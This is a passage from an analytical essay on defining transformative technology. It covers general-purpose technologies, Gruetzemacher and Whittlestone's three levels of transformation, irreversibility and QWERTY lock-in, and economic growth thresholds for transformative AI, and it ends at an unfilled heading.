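- A technology system is a set of industries that grows up around a radical innovation. Television led to makers of receivers and broadcasting equipment, and it changed advertising and film.
- A technological revolution joins several systems that depend on one another, such as microprocessors, computers, software and the internet.

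A revolution brings a new techno-economic paradigm, a shared understanding of the best way to run a business: which inputs to buy, which methods to use and how to organise people. The paradigm starts in the new industries, then spreads to the rest of the economy and eventually to government. In the 1960s, for example, government ministries had the same sort of hierarchies and operating manuals as large mass-production companies.

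Each revolution centres on a key input that meets four conditions. It is obviously cheap and getting cheaper, its supply seems inexhaustible for the foreseeable future, it has uses everywhere, and it makes capital and labour more powerful and less costly. Perez identifies five such inputs since the 1770s: water power, coal, steel, oil and microprocessors.

Electricity, the standard example of a general-purpose technology, is not on that list. Perez treats it as one of the new industries and infrastructures of an age of steel that began in 1875. The individual electric motor belongs to that age, while the assembly line and the suburb belong to an age of oil and the car that began in 1908. The changes that led from the motor to the suburb therefore span two revolutions with different key inputs, so it would be a mistake to credit them all to electricity. In her scheme, the laser would count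 as a radical innovation that joined the information revolution without starting a new one.

Perez also helps to explain why new technologies often fit badly with existing structures. While a paradigm lasts, firms, consumers and public institutions adapt to it, and their habits and investments favour inventions compatible with it. The better they adapt, the harder it is to introduce the next set of technologies. Competition eventually forces firms to change, but public institutions face less of this pressure and have typically lagged by twenty or thirty years. Lipsey and colleagues' facilitating structure is thus partly shaped by earlier technologies. For example, factories suited electric motors poorly because manufacturers had designed them around steam engines and water wheels.

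Bekar and colleagues consider the paradigm useful for history but think it includes far too much to be the basis of a formal model. It is also partly defined by its effects, because Perez calls a group of technologies a revolution only if it has the power to transform the whole economy. The conditions for a key input are more promising, since anyone can track an input's price and estimate its supply while a technology is still spreading. But Perez illustrates them only with inputs that did lead to revolutions. Testing how well the conditions predict upheaval would also require counting the inputs that met all four and changed little.

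### Whether effects belong in the definition

Jovanovic and Rousseau define a general-purpose technology partly by its lasting effect on the whole economy. If that effect must be a visible surge in growth, the definition could exclude important technologies. Suppose output per worker grows by 2 per cent a year both before and after a new technology arrives, but would have slowed to 1 per cent without it. The statistics show no change, although the technology is responsible for half the growth. Bekar and colleagues think general-purpose technologies normally work this way. Investment in existing methods brings diminishing returns, and a new technology sustains growth by creating new investment opportunities. If sustaining growth counts as an effect on the whole economy, applying Jovanovic and Rousseau's definition requires estimating how the economy would have grown without the technology.

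Bekar and colleagues leave effects on output and productivity out of their definition, but one of their six characteristics is a link to technologies that transform society. This doesn't bring output or productivity back into the definition, because the characteristic concerns a connection between technologies, and a technology can transform society without a surge in productivity. The car, for example, could change where people live whether or not it produced such a surge.

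If a technology must be linked to social change to count as general-purpose, the laser is a poor example of a general-purpose technology that spread without upheaval. It could meet the requirement through the internet, which relies on lasers to send data through optical fibre, but then it would no longer be a clear case of a technology that spread without upheaval. The explanation based on fit is meant to show why general-purpose technologies differ in their social effects, so it needs a definition of "general-purpose" that does not require social change.

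### Judging fit in advance

The explanation would be circular if people called a technology a poor fit with the existing structure only after seeing the upheaval. To test it, someone would have to describe that structure, predict which parts the technology would make people rebuild, and later check whether they did.

In 1895, electric motors ran the looms at the mill in Taftville much as steam engines had. Electricity fitted the existing factory very well at that stage because manufacturers were using it only as a substitute for steam. An observer could easily have misjudged the technology from this early use.

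Spaulding's reasoning suggests a better test, which is to ask what costs remain after the new technology replaces the old one, and whether it could remove them if people changed the arrangement around it. A large factory often had thousands of feet of shafting and belts that ran all day, and small motors could remove the cost of running them. An engineer could work this out without predicting the future of the economy. The test could show that manufacturers had a reason to rebuild their factories, but nobody could have used it to predict the growth of suburbs.

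Bekar and colleagues want models in which nobody can identify a general-purpose technology in advance, because the steam engine, the computer and the internet all began with narrow uses and became general-purpose by combining with other technologies. Without knowing a technology's eventual uses, nobody can say which institutions it will fail to fit. Bekar and colleagues also acknowledge that no formal model yet shows how general-purpose technologies transform the structure of society. The claim that they do so rests on historical examples, and historians have paid most attention to technologies that caused upheaval.

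We cannot predict what will change just from knowing that a technology fits the existing structure poorly, because people can alter the technology instead of the structure. Lipsey's example is the Japanese car industry after the Second World War. Japan's trade ministry kept American car makers from producing in the country, and the protected market was too small for its many domestic firms to use American mass production efficiently. The ministry therefore tried to merge the firms into a few monopolies, each making one type of vehicle. The firms resisted and, led by Toyota, developed lean production over two decades, which let them build cars efficiently on a much smaller scale.

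## Irreversibility, breadth and extremity: three levels of transformation

People call electricity, nuclear weapons and the industrial revolution transformative, although the changes they brought differ enormously in scale. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think these cases all involved practically irreversible change. Once people used the technologies in key parts of society, there was no realistic way to return to how things were.

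They then sort the cases by breadth, which is how many aspects of life a change affects, and extremity, which is how large the change is relative to its period. The period matters because standards move. If average income doubled over a century, that would have been remarkable in 1700 but would be slow growth today. The result is three levels:

- A narrowly transformative technology could bring practically irreversible change mainly in one domain, such as war or education. The model is nuclear weapons.
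- A transformative technology could bring practically irreversible change broad enough to affect most important aspects of life and society. The models are electricity and the internal combustion engine, and a key sign is a rise in productivity throughout the economy.
- A radically transformative technology meets the same standard of breadth, and its effects could also be extreme enough to shift the main measures of human progress and well-being, as happened in the industrial revolution.

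Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone wrote these definitions for AI, but they can also be applied to other technologies. Their 2019 preprint had only the upper two levels, and the final version, published in *Futures* in 2022, added the narrow one. The narrow level covers technologies like nuclear weapons, and it allows a technology to count as transformative in some sense long before it affects most of society.

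Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use history to separate the upper two levels. They take a list of five technological transformations since 1770 from Robert Ayres and link each to one or more general-purpose technologies. The second, from 1825 to 1850, is linked to factories and railways. They find that none of the five changed the main measures of progress as widely as the industrial revolution did. But Ayres treats the first two together as equivalent to the first industrial revolution. Several lesser transformations may therefore add up to a radical one, in which case a technology's level depends partly on the length of the period considered.

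### What counts as irreversible

Electricity passes Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's test of irreversibility, that no motivated group could undo the change. Dismantling a country's power stations is physically possible, but too many lives now depend on electricity.

The idea of irreversibility draws on ecological economics. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, defines reversibility as the ability to maintain and restore "the functional performance of a system". Reversibility comes in degrees, with complete irreversibility at one end, and depends on how long the effects last, how much it would cost to revoke the action, and whether something else could replace what was lost.

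Suppose a dam floods a valley. The effects last as long as the dam stands, and removing it would be expensive. The farmers' loss is replaceable if they valued the valley only for its harvest, because equally good land elsewhere would make up for it. Nothing would make up for the loss to farmers who valued that particular valley.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone turn this scale into a yes-or-no question. This makes the levels easier to use but hides large differences in how hard it is to go back. The answer also depends on who is trying to go back, which the question doesn't specify. A household can give up electricity and a monastery might manage it, but a modern city cannot.

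Whether a change is "practically irreversible" can vary over time, because it depends on the knowledge and resources people have. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that advanced AI might make it possible to undo changes that once looked permanent. Their example is the economic inequality that colonialism left between nations, which they think AI could either erase or strengthen. Judging irreversibility by what people can do at a given time is reasonable for policy, because a government deciding whether to allow something needs to know whether it could correct a mistake with the means it is likely to have.

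Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone leave reversible harms out of the framework, which is a serious omission if the aim is to decide which technologies deserve attention. Suppose a new technology caused mass unemployment for twenty years, and the economy then recovered completely. People who were forty when it began would have lost most of their remaining careers, but the framework would not count this as transformation at any level because the change was reversed.

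### Lock-in and the QWERTY keyboard

A change can become hard to undo even if nobody set out to make it permanent. Economists explain this by path dependence, in which early events, including accidents, constrain what people can do later. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) modelled a market in which each technology improves as more people adopt it. Small chance events could lock the economy into one technology. The winner was not necessarily the best, nobody could have predicted it from ordinary knowledge of supply and demand, and standard taxes or subsidies could not easily dislodge it. In an earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) noted that the overall outcome can be inefficient even if every individual chooses perfectly rationally.

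The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traces it to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a patent on a writing machine in 1867. Its typebars jammed if the typist struck them in quick succession, and Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys to reduce the jamming. The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873 and finished the layout. The machine sold badly at first, and at the start of the 1880s there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States.

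By then other inventors had built typewriters without typebars, which didn't need a layout that kept typebars from jamming. Some sold machines with an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell more than 70 per cent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of these machines began to offer QWERTY as an option.

David explains this by the arrival of touch typing in the late 1880s, which people first developed for Remington's keyboard. Three conditions then worked together:

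- Typewriters and typists had to match. A machine was worth more to an employer if plenty of typists knew its layout, and a layout was worth more to a typist if plenty of offices used it.
- The cost of using a layout fell as more people adopted it.
- Typists could not easily switch once they had learned a layout, while manufacturers could change the keys on their machines cheaply. The manufacturers therefore adapted to the typists.

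David compares the process to drawing balls from an urn. Start with one red ball and one blue ball, draw one at random, and put it back with another of the same colour. If the first draw is red, the urn holds two red and one blue, and the chance of red rises from 1/2 to 2/3. In this simple version the shares eventually settle down, but they can settle at any split. Now suppose success attracts further success more strongly, so that with r red balls and b blue ones

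chance of red = r² / (r² + b²)

After one red draw the chance of another is 4/5, and after two it is 9/10. In the long run one colour's share approaches 100 per cent. Nobody can tell at the start which colour it will be, and the first few draws matter most.

*Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry, describes a similar pattern in railways. Builders of new lines have nearly always used the gauge of the lines they connect to, even when their engineers preferred another. Once a line is built, its operator is reluctant to convert it unless neighbouring lines are converted too.

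Researchers disagree about whether QWERTY is a bad keyboard. August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented a rival layout in 1932, and David cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists who retrained on it recovered the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. But Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reviewed typing experiments, ergonomic studies and the early competition between keyboards, and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak's layout.

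In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis later argued that writers on path dependence conflate three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that past choices constrain present ones, which is true of any economy with durable equipment. The second is that people are stuck with an inferior choice, but nobody could have known better when it was made. That outcome is regrettable, but no one made an avoidable error. The strongest is that people are stuck with an inferior choice even though a better option was known and feasible. Liebowitz and Margolis see only this last claim as a challenge to standard economics. David (1997), in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, replied that this classification is of limited use for studying history and misleading about policy.

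Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone need only the weakest of these claims, because they use lock-in to describe changes that persist, whether or not something better was available. But the dispute still matters to them. If Liebowitz and Margolis are right, hardly anyone has had a good reason to abandon QWERTY, so its survival does not show that people would fail if they tried. If David's figures are right, retraining would have paid for itself within ten days of full-time work, and a determined government could have organised it. On either view, QWERTY is locked in by Arthur's standard, since ordinary market pressure will not shift it. However, it probably does not meet the stricter standard of a change that no motivated group could undo.

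Even if QWERTY is practically irreversible, it is not transformative in any ordinary sense, because offices would have produced much the same documents with a different keyboard layout. But the narrow level, read literally, might include it, since typing is a specific domain and the definition has no minimum size for the change. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone elsewhere describe the narrow case as an important impact on an important domain. The definition should include that requirement, because without it any durable technical standard could qualify.

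### Could people uninvent nuclear weapons?

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone hold that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945 irreversibly changed how great powers weigh the prospect of war with one another. Those who agree often argue that nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build the bomb.

Nuclear weapons may be less irreversible than they seem, because the knowledge needed to make them could be lost. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) drew on the history of the weapons' spread and their designers' recollections. They concluded that much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people carry it as skill and never fully write it down. If design work stopped and no new generation learned the craft, nuclear weapons would be uninvented in an important though qualified sense, and making them again would partly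 require reinventing them.

According to an article in The Independent, the physicists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, expected the hard part to be producing the plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

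Ritchie (2023) asks in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* how governments could make disarmament hard to reverse. He argues that they would have to dismantle a whole system of materials, skills, institutions and beliefs about what the weapons mean, and let the tacit knowledge fade.

This work shows that nuclear weapons may be less permanent than people assume, but not that relations between great powers could return to what they were in 1944. *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back*, from Foreign Policy in Focus, discusses the idea that disarmed states could still deter each other by being able to resume production, though relearning weapons design after a long gap might be very difficult. Even a small chance that a rival could rebuild would affect a government's plans.

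Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's verdict also depends on who counts as a "motivated group". It is sound if the group is a protest movement or a single state, because even a nuclear power that gave up its weapons would leave its rivals with theirs. But all the nuclear-armed governments acting together might undo a good deal of the change, so the verdict is much less certain for them.

### The three tests applied to five technologies

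In the table, "theirs" marks a verdict that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give, and "inference" marks one that follows from applying their tests to the evidence about the technology.

| Technology | Practically irreversible? | Broad? | Extreme? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Yes (theirs) | Yes, almost all aspects of life (theirs) | Less than the industrial revolution (theirs) | Transformative (theirs) |
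| Nuclear weapons | Yes (theirs) | No, a few domains (theirs) | Yes, within those domains (theirs) | Narrowly transformative (theirs) |
| Steam power | Yes (theirs) | Yes (theirs) | Perhaps, in combination with other technologies (theirs) | Disputed candidate for radically transformative (theirs) |
| Lasers | Probably (inference) | Many uses, but modest change in most of them (inference) | No (inference) | Narrowly transformative at most (inference) |
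| QWERTY keyboard | Locked in (theirs), but doubtful on the strict test (inference) | No (inference) | No (inference) | None (inference) |

Steam power is the only one of the five that might reach the top level. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call it a possible candidate but note that researchers disagree, and they know of no clear evidence that any single technology has caused radical transformation alone. They attribute such transformations to clusters of technologies, possibly together with other changes in society. The agricultural and industrial revolutions are therefore the historical models for the top level, but no single technology is an undisputed example of it.

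Lasers are a problem for the middle level. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone model this level on past general-purpose technologies, and write as though such technologies have widespread and practically irreversible effects by definition. Lasers meet Bekar and colleagues' definition of a general-purpose technology. Their effects are probably irreversible in practice, because the internet now depends on them, but most uses of lasers changed little in the activities around them.

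Many sectors use lasers, but lasers have changed relatively few aspects of life. The middle level is defined by effects on life and society, so breadth should count the aspects of life a technology changes rather than the sectors that use it. A technology can therefore be general-purpose without being transformative in Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's sense. Someone who gives lasers more credit for the internet could place them higher, and the framework has no rule for dividing credit among technologies that work together.

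### When breadth and extremity come apart

The three levels form a single scale because Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone assume that breadth and extremity rise together. Without that assumption, they would need a two-dimensional grid to distinguish changes that are narrow but extreme from those that are broad but mild.

They describe technologies like nuclear weapons, their own model of narrow transformation, as having "an extreme impact on a narrow yet important part" of life. Lasers are a plausible example of the opposite, a broad but less extreme impact. Ranking technologies on a single scale puts nuclear weapons below electricity, which suggests that they matter less. A grid with separate axes for breadth and extremity would show that the two differ in kind, without requiring anyone to decide whether changing how great powers fight matters less than changing how everyone lights a room.

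According to a summary by the research organisation Convergence Analysis, Ben Garfinkel reserves the word "revolutionary" for general-purpose technologies that support an especially fundamental change in economic production, such as domesticated crops and the steam engine. Steam clearly qualifies under this definition, whereas Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone hesitate over how to classify it. The drawback is that the definition excludes all weapons, however much they change the world.

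Breadth is also hard to measure. The middle level requires effects on "most important aspects of life and society", but Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone don't list these aspects or explain how to weigh them. Nuclear weapons are narrow if war is one aspect among ten, but look broader if alliances, military budgets, energy supply and the fear of annihilation are counted separately. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone acknowledge the difficulty and hope that economists will find more objective ways to define both dimensions.

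Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest a rise in productivity across the economy as a sign of the middle level, which economists can at least look for. But Ristuccia and Solomou found no general boost to manufacturing productivity from electrical power in five countries. If such a rise were required, this finding would cast doubt on electricity, the framework's standard example. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call the rise only an indicator, so electricity can still qualify, but they have no decisive test.

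### Potential and actual change

All three definitions refer to a technology's *potential*, which lets people apply them before the effects arrive but makes a classification hard to refute. If a technology has had little effect after thirty years, defenders of the classification can reply that the potential remains.

The word also conflicts with the framework's classification of nuclear weapons as narrow. A large nuclear war would wreck trade, government, health care and food supply, and many of the losses would be permanent, so nuclear weapons meet the tests for radical transformation if judged by their potential. They count as narrow only if judged by what has happened since 1945, a period without such a war. The framework also classifies electricity by its actual effects. It thus classifies past technologies by their record and future ones by their possibilities, which makes comparisons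 between the two unreliable.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone concede that a technology they class as narrow might have far wider effects if it led to an unprecedented conflict between great powers. They don't extend the point, but it applies to any technology that could plausibly start or worsen such a war. The range of a technology's uses is a poor guide to how widespread the damage would be if one of them went badly wrong.

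Later writers have changed the definition in different ways. Convergence Analysis defines transformative AI as AI that "causes significant, irreversible changes broad enough to impact all of society". This drops "potential" and makes the claim easier to check, but only after the changes have happened. López Lobo and Del Ser Lorente (2024), in *Can Transformative AI Shape a New Age for Our Civilization?*, cite the levels but use the term for AI with the potential for significant and far-reaching transformation. They keep "potential", which makes the claim harder to check, and drop the test of irreversibility, the most distinctive part of the framework.

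Attaching conditions to the forecast would be a better fix. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone sometimes do this, writing that a technology could transform a domain *if* people used it widely there. An investigator could test such a claim by finding places where the technology is already widely used and checking whether anyone who tried to withdraw it succeeded. Adding a date by which the change should appear would make the claim even easier to test.

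### Whether lesser transformations give warning

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone leave open whether the lower levels of transformation come before the higher ones. If radical change always followed years of lesser change, governments could watch for the lesser change and plan accordingly. Otherwise, they would have to prepare before seeing any warning signs.

The definitions leave open whether smaller transformations must come before a radical one. Anything radically transformative also meets the middle level's standard of breadth, but that concerns the size of the change, which could still come all at once. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone allow that a discontinuous advance might have radical effects without any smaller ones first.

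Transformations on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions are rare. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think that a single general-purpose technology drove each of these two, at least initially. Plant domestication drove the first and steam power the second. Ayres dates the shift from water power to large-scale use of coal to 1770–1800 and the application of steam to textiles and railways to 1825–1850, so people had decades to notice steam's early effects before the railways spread.

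But a warning sign is useful only if it rarely appears when no larger change follows. Electricity caused a middle-level transformation but, on Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's account, has not by itself led to a radical one. Nuclear weapons transformed war but did not lead, at least directly, to any broader transformation. An observer who treated every such change as a sign of another industrial revolution would have been wrong more often than right. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone ask why steam power led to change on a different scale from electricity. Until someone can answer that, the early stages of the two kinds of change will look much alike.

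Nuclear weapons also show that a narrow transformation can arrive with little public warning. The Manhattan Project was secret, and most governments learned what the bomb could do when the United States used it.

The time between lesser and larger transformations matters as much as their order. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think AI could have effects as large as electricity's in much less time, because so many existing information technologies already incorporate it. With earlier general-purpose technologies, entrepreneurs had time to find new uses for the labour that machines replaced. A faster transition would make that harder. Lesser transformations could still come first, but too soon before the larger one for governments to act on the warning.

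## Change on the scale of the industrial revolution: growth thresholds and how they could be crossed

Both Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's radically transformative level use the industrial revolution as a benchmark. Karnofsky chose it, along with the agricultural revolution, because he thinks both permanently changed the nature of civilisation. He thinks both came largely from new technologies and ideas that people developed using their intelligence. A technology that supplied intelligence might therefore start a third transition. He argues against dismissing that possibility as unprecedented, since two such transitions have happened in about 10,000 years, one of them within the past 300.

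### How large the industrial revolution was

In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, Muehlhauser looked for measures of human well-being with estimates going back to 1000 BCE. He settled on six: life expectancy, GDP per person, the share of people in extreme poverty, energy use per person, war-making capacity and the share of people living in a democracy. War-making capacity is a rough guide to overall technological power, since a society that can send bombs across the world in hours can also send people and goods. He found no usable long-run measure of happiness or of the quality of people's relationships.

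Before industrialisation, average life expectancy seems to have stayed between about 25 and 30 years. By 2000 it was about 36 years above its earlier peak. World GDP per head, in 1990 dollars, stayed between roughly $90 and $200 until 1800, then reached $300 in 1850, $679 in 1900 and $6,539 in 2000. Muehlhauser judges that no other event in recorded history had an effect close to the industrial revolution's on these measures, including the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and the two world wars. He leaves out the agricultural revolution because most of it happened before recorded history.

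Morris (2010), in *Social Development*, found a similar pattern with an index of how well societies master their surroundings "to get things done". The index adds up scores for energy use, city size, war-making capacity and information technology, and the region that led on each measure in 2000 gets 250 points for it. The most developed part of the West scored 43 points in total in the year 1, 51 in 1800, 170 in 1900 and 906 in 2000.

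These two studies are not independent, because Muehlhauser took his figures for energy and war-making from Morris. Morris's total also depends heavily on what he chose to include. War-making capacity and information technology together scored less than 1 point in 1800 and 500 in 2000, so they account for almost 60 per cent of the West's rise. Energy use rose only about sixfold. Morris thinks his scores are probably within 10 per cent of the truth and shows that errors of that size would not change the basic pattern, but a different choice of traits could change the total by much more.

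The change also built up slowly. About 86 per cent of the West's rise on Morris's index after 1800 came in the twentieth century. On the estimates Muehlhauser uses, GDP per head grew by about 1.6 per cent a year between 1850 and 1900 and 2.3 per cent a year over the following century. These rates seem ordinary today, but they lasted long enough to produce the largest change in recorded history.

### A cluster of changes

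The industrial revolution is an awkward benchmark for a single technology. Crawford (2022) complains that many accounts focus on steam and coal, when the revolution was part of much broader and longer trends. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, finds that steam eventually had a large effect on productivity, but only after a substantial lag, so it was a minor factor in the early decades.

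In Crafts's view, the essence of the first industrial revolution was a new method of invention, which sped up technological progress in the long run, though productivity did not grow rapidly at first. If Crafts is right, the closest modern parallel would be a technology that makes research more productive, rather than a new source of power.

It is also uncertain how much of the later improvement in people's lives the industrial revolution caused. Muehlhauser assumes for convenience that it was the main cause, but says this assumption is "quite plausibly wrong". In *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?*, the research group AI Impacts presents a crude graph on which the industrial revolution falls almost exactly on the earlier trend in world output. The group has not investigated the question further. If the trend is real, growth had already been accelerating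 for thousands of years, and eighteenth-century machines continued that acceleration.

Two of the three descriptions in Karnofsky's definition require people to see a technology as the most significant driver of a transition. Steam might not meet that requirement. AI could also be one of several causes of an equally large transition, alongside cheap energy or advances in biology, and people might then disagree about whether it had been transformative.

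### Three thresholds

Some writers replace the historical comparison with a growth rate. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, started from the estimate that annual growth in world output rose tenfold, from about 0.1 per cent before 1700 to about 1 per cent after 1850. World output now grows by 2 to 3 per cent a year, so a similar acceleration would bring growth to 20 to 30 per cent. Under Cotra's definition, software is transformative if using it everywhere it was profitable would raise growth that much.

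In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) defines explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30 per cent a year, and studies whether it could happen before 2100. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses a more exact test, which requires world output in some year to exceed 130 per cent of its highest level in any earlier year. If a disaster cut output from 100 to 50 and it recovered to 80 the next year, the 60 per cent growth would not count, because 80 is below 130.

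*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets a much lower threshold. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), it defines transformative AI as AI that increases growth in total factor productivity to at least 3 to 5 times its historical average, which the table assumes is 1 per cent a year.

| Case | What grows | Annual growth | Time to double | Size after 20 years |
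|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trend | World output | 3% | 23 years | 1.8 times |
| Cotra | World output | 20–30% | 3.8–2.6 years | 38–190 times |
| Davidson | World output | Over 30% | Under 2.6 years | Over 190 times |
| Recent trend | Total factor productivity | 1% | 70 years | 1.2 times |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Total factor productivity | 3–5% | 23–14 years | 1.8–2.7 times |

Productivity growth can be converted into output growth. When productivity rises, firms earn more and invest in more equipment, which raises output further. If capital eventually grows as fast as output and receives one third of national income, output per worker grows 1.5 times as fast as total factor productivity. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' threshold then implies growth of 4.5 to 7.5 per cent a year in output per worker. To reach 30 per cent in this way, total factor productivity would have to grow by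 20 per cent a year, 20 times its historical average.

The same forecast can therefore count as transformative under one definition and fall far short under another. In the most extreme scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, GDP is 32 per cent higher by 2030. Spread evenly over four years, that gain would add about 7 percentage points to annual growth. This would probably meet Brynjolfsson and colleagues' definition, but it is far below the 30 per cent threshold. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says the scenario goes well beyond several mainstream estimates, which are closer to 1.5 points a year.

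Even the lowest threshold is high compared with the growth most economists expect. Davidson cites a survey in which every expert thought it 90 per cent likely that growth in GDP per head would average less than 5 per cent a year until 2100. He cautions that the survey did not prompt the experts to consider advanced AI, and that few of them specialise in forecasts over such long periods.

None of the thresholds specifies how long the faster growth must last. World GDP per head rose about 33-fold between 1800 and 2000. The same increase would take about 13 years at 30 per cent growth, 48 years at 7.5 per cent and 79 years at 4.5 per cent. Growth at Brynjolfsson and colleagues' threshold could therefore produce a change as large as the one that followed the industrial revolution if it lasted two or three generations. A single year of growth at just over 30 per cent would meet the test in *Explosive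 growth from AI automation* but make the world only about a third richer.

High growth rates do, however, show how little time people would have to adjust. *The Great Inflection?*, a debate in the magazine Asterisk, includes the calculation that ten years of growth at 20 per cent would equal about 90 years at 2 per cent. A lower rate sustained for decades might eventually make people just as rich, but it would give schools, courts and tax systems far longer to respond.

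### What output figures miss

A growth threshold is useful only if GDP captures the change. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* summarises work by the economists Coyle and Poquiz on what GDP misses, including digital services with no price and improvements in the quality of personalised services. If a free AI tutor replaced paid lessons, measured output could fall even though more people were learning.

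Growth could also mislead in the opposite direction, by crossing the threshold without the improvements in well-being that Muehlhauser found after the industrial revolution. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) argues that an economy could produce more goods and services while people's health, trust in each other and control over their lives got worse.

Growth is one of nine challenges in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' research agenda on transformative AI, along with others such as income distribution, decision-making power and safety risks. A productivity threshold is a reasonable way to identify a very large economic change, but a society could change greatly in most of the other areas without reaching it. Muehlhauser's approach of tracking several measures is less tidy but would detect more kinds of change.

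### A higher level or faster growth

A short burst of growth is hard to tell apart from a lasting acceleration while it is happening. Suppose productivity normally grows by 1 per cent a year, and a new technology gradually makes every worker 10 per cent more productive over a decade. Growth will be about 2 per cent during that decade and then return to 1 per cent. After 50 years, productivity will be 1.8 times its original level, compared with 2.7 times if growth had stayed at 2 per cent. For the first ten years, the figures would look the same in both cases.

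The light bulb had a one-time effect of this kind. Baily and colleagues describe general-purpose technologies as producing an overlapping series of such increases. Improvements in the technology also keep raising the productivity that firms can reach.

Baily and colleagues' third category is inventions that make research more efficient, which they call "inventions of methods of invention". These inventions, such as the compound microscope, can help researchers observe, analyse, communicate or organise their work. Baily and colleagues argue that such inventions raise productivity growth for a sustained period by lowering the cost of research.

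Kishtainy (2025) observes in *A New Industrial Revolution?* that a general-purpose technology often involves a new method of invention. Baily and colleagues think generative AI has the characteristics of both. They conclude only that this is an encouraging sign for the level of productivity, because the effect on growth depends on how quickly firms reach that level.

### How research produces growth

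Whether a better method of invention raises growth permanently depends on how hard it is to find new ideas. Economists often describe the production of ideas with an equation such as

growth of A = θ × S / A^β

Here A is the level of technology, S is the amount of research effort and θ is how productive that effort is. The exponent β measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas as technology advances. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at the same rate forever. If β is 2, once technology has doubled, the same researchers achieve a quarter of the original growth rate.

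The evidence suggests that β is greater than 0. Davidson notes that the number of researchers has grown exponentially over the past 80 years, while growth in GDP per head in the richest countries has been roughly constant. In this equation, technology's long-run growth rate equals the growth rate of research effort divided by β. With β at 2, research effort has to grow by 4 per cent a year to keep technology growing by 2 per cent. Davidson also considers stagnation highly plausible, because the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly as population growth falls.

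Suppose a new instrument makes every researcher twice as productive, so θ doubles. Growth in technology jumps from 2 to 4 per cent, but the easier discoveries run out sooner and growth drifts back to 2 per cent. Technology ends up about 1.4 times as advanced as it would otherwise have been. A single method of invention then works much like the light bulb, though its effect on growth may take longer to fade. Baily and colleagues' claim of a sustained increase in growth holds for longer if ideas get harder to find only slowly, or if new methods of invention keep arriving.

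Research effort has to grow faster for the acceleration to last. Davidson thinks this happened for most of history, because new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. *Culture and the Great Escape* argues that living standards nevertheless stagnated before the industrial revolution because the population grew until it had absorbed each gain in productivity. In the estimates Davidson uses, annual growth in world output first passed 0.03 per cent around 5000 BCE, 0.3 per cent around 1400 and 3 per cent shortly after 1900.

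Around 1880, people in the richest countries began to have fewer children as they grew wealthier. Higher output no longer led to more people, and growth soon stopped accelerating. The theory fits this history well, although estimates of output in 5000 BCE are very rough.

### When machines do the research

If machines could do research as well as people, higher output could again lead to more research, because people would spend part of that output on more machines. *Forecasting transformative AI* describes systems that could take over essentially all the human work involved in speeding up scientific and technological progress. S in the equation would then depend on how many such machines people could build and run, rather than how many scientists they could train.

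This does not guarantee that growth will accelerate. With β at 2, research effort must quadruple each time technology doubles just to keep growth constant. Growth falls by a quarter if the doubling makes people rich enough to run only three times as much machine research, and rises by a quarter if they can run five times as much. Davidson's expectation of faster growth therefore depends both on whether machines can do the research and on how much extra research each advance pays for.

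In the second case, each doubling of technology takes four fifths as long as the last one. If the first takes 10 years, the next takes 8 and the one after that 6.4. All these periods add up to 50 years, so the equation predicts an infinite number of doublings in that time. Davidson lists this implication among the objections to such models. Energy and materials are finite, so the equation must fail at some point, but this does not establish whether it would fail before or after growth reached 30 per cent.

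A curve that fits estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE has the same problem. Extending it gives infinite output in 2047. Davidson gives the curve some weight for long-range predictions, because it draws on the longest record, but relies more on the steady growth of the past 150 years for the near future. *Explosive growth from AI automation* likewise warns against high confidence, since the models behind such predictions have never been tested at anything like these growth rates.

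### When machines replace most labour

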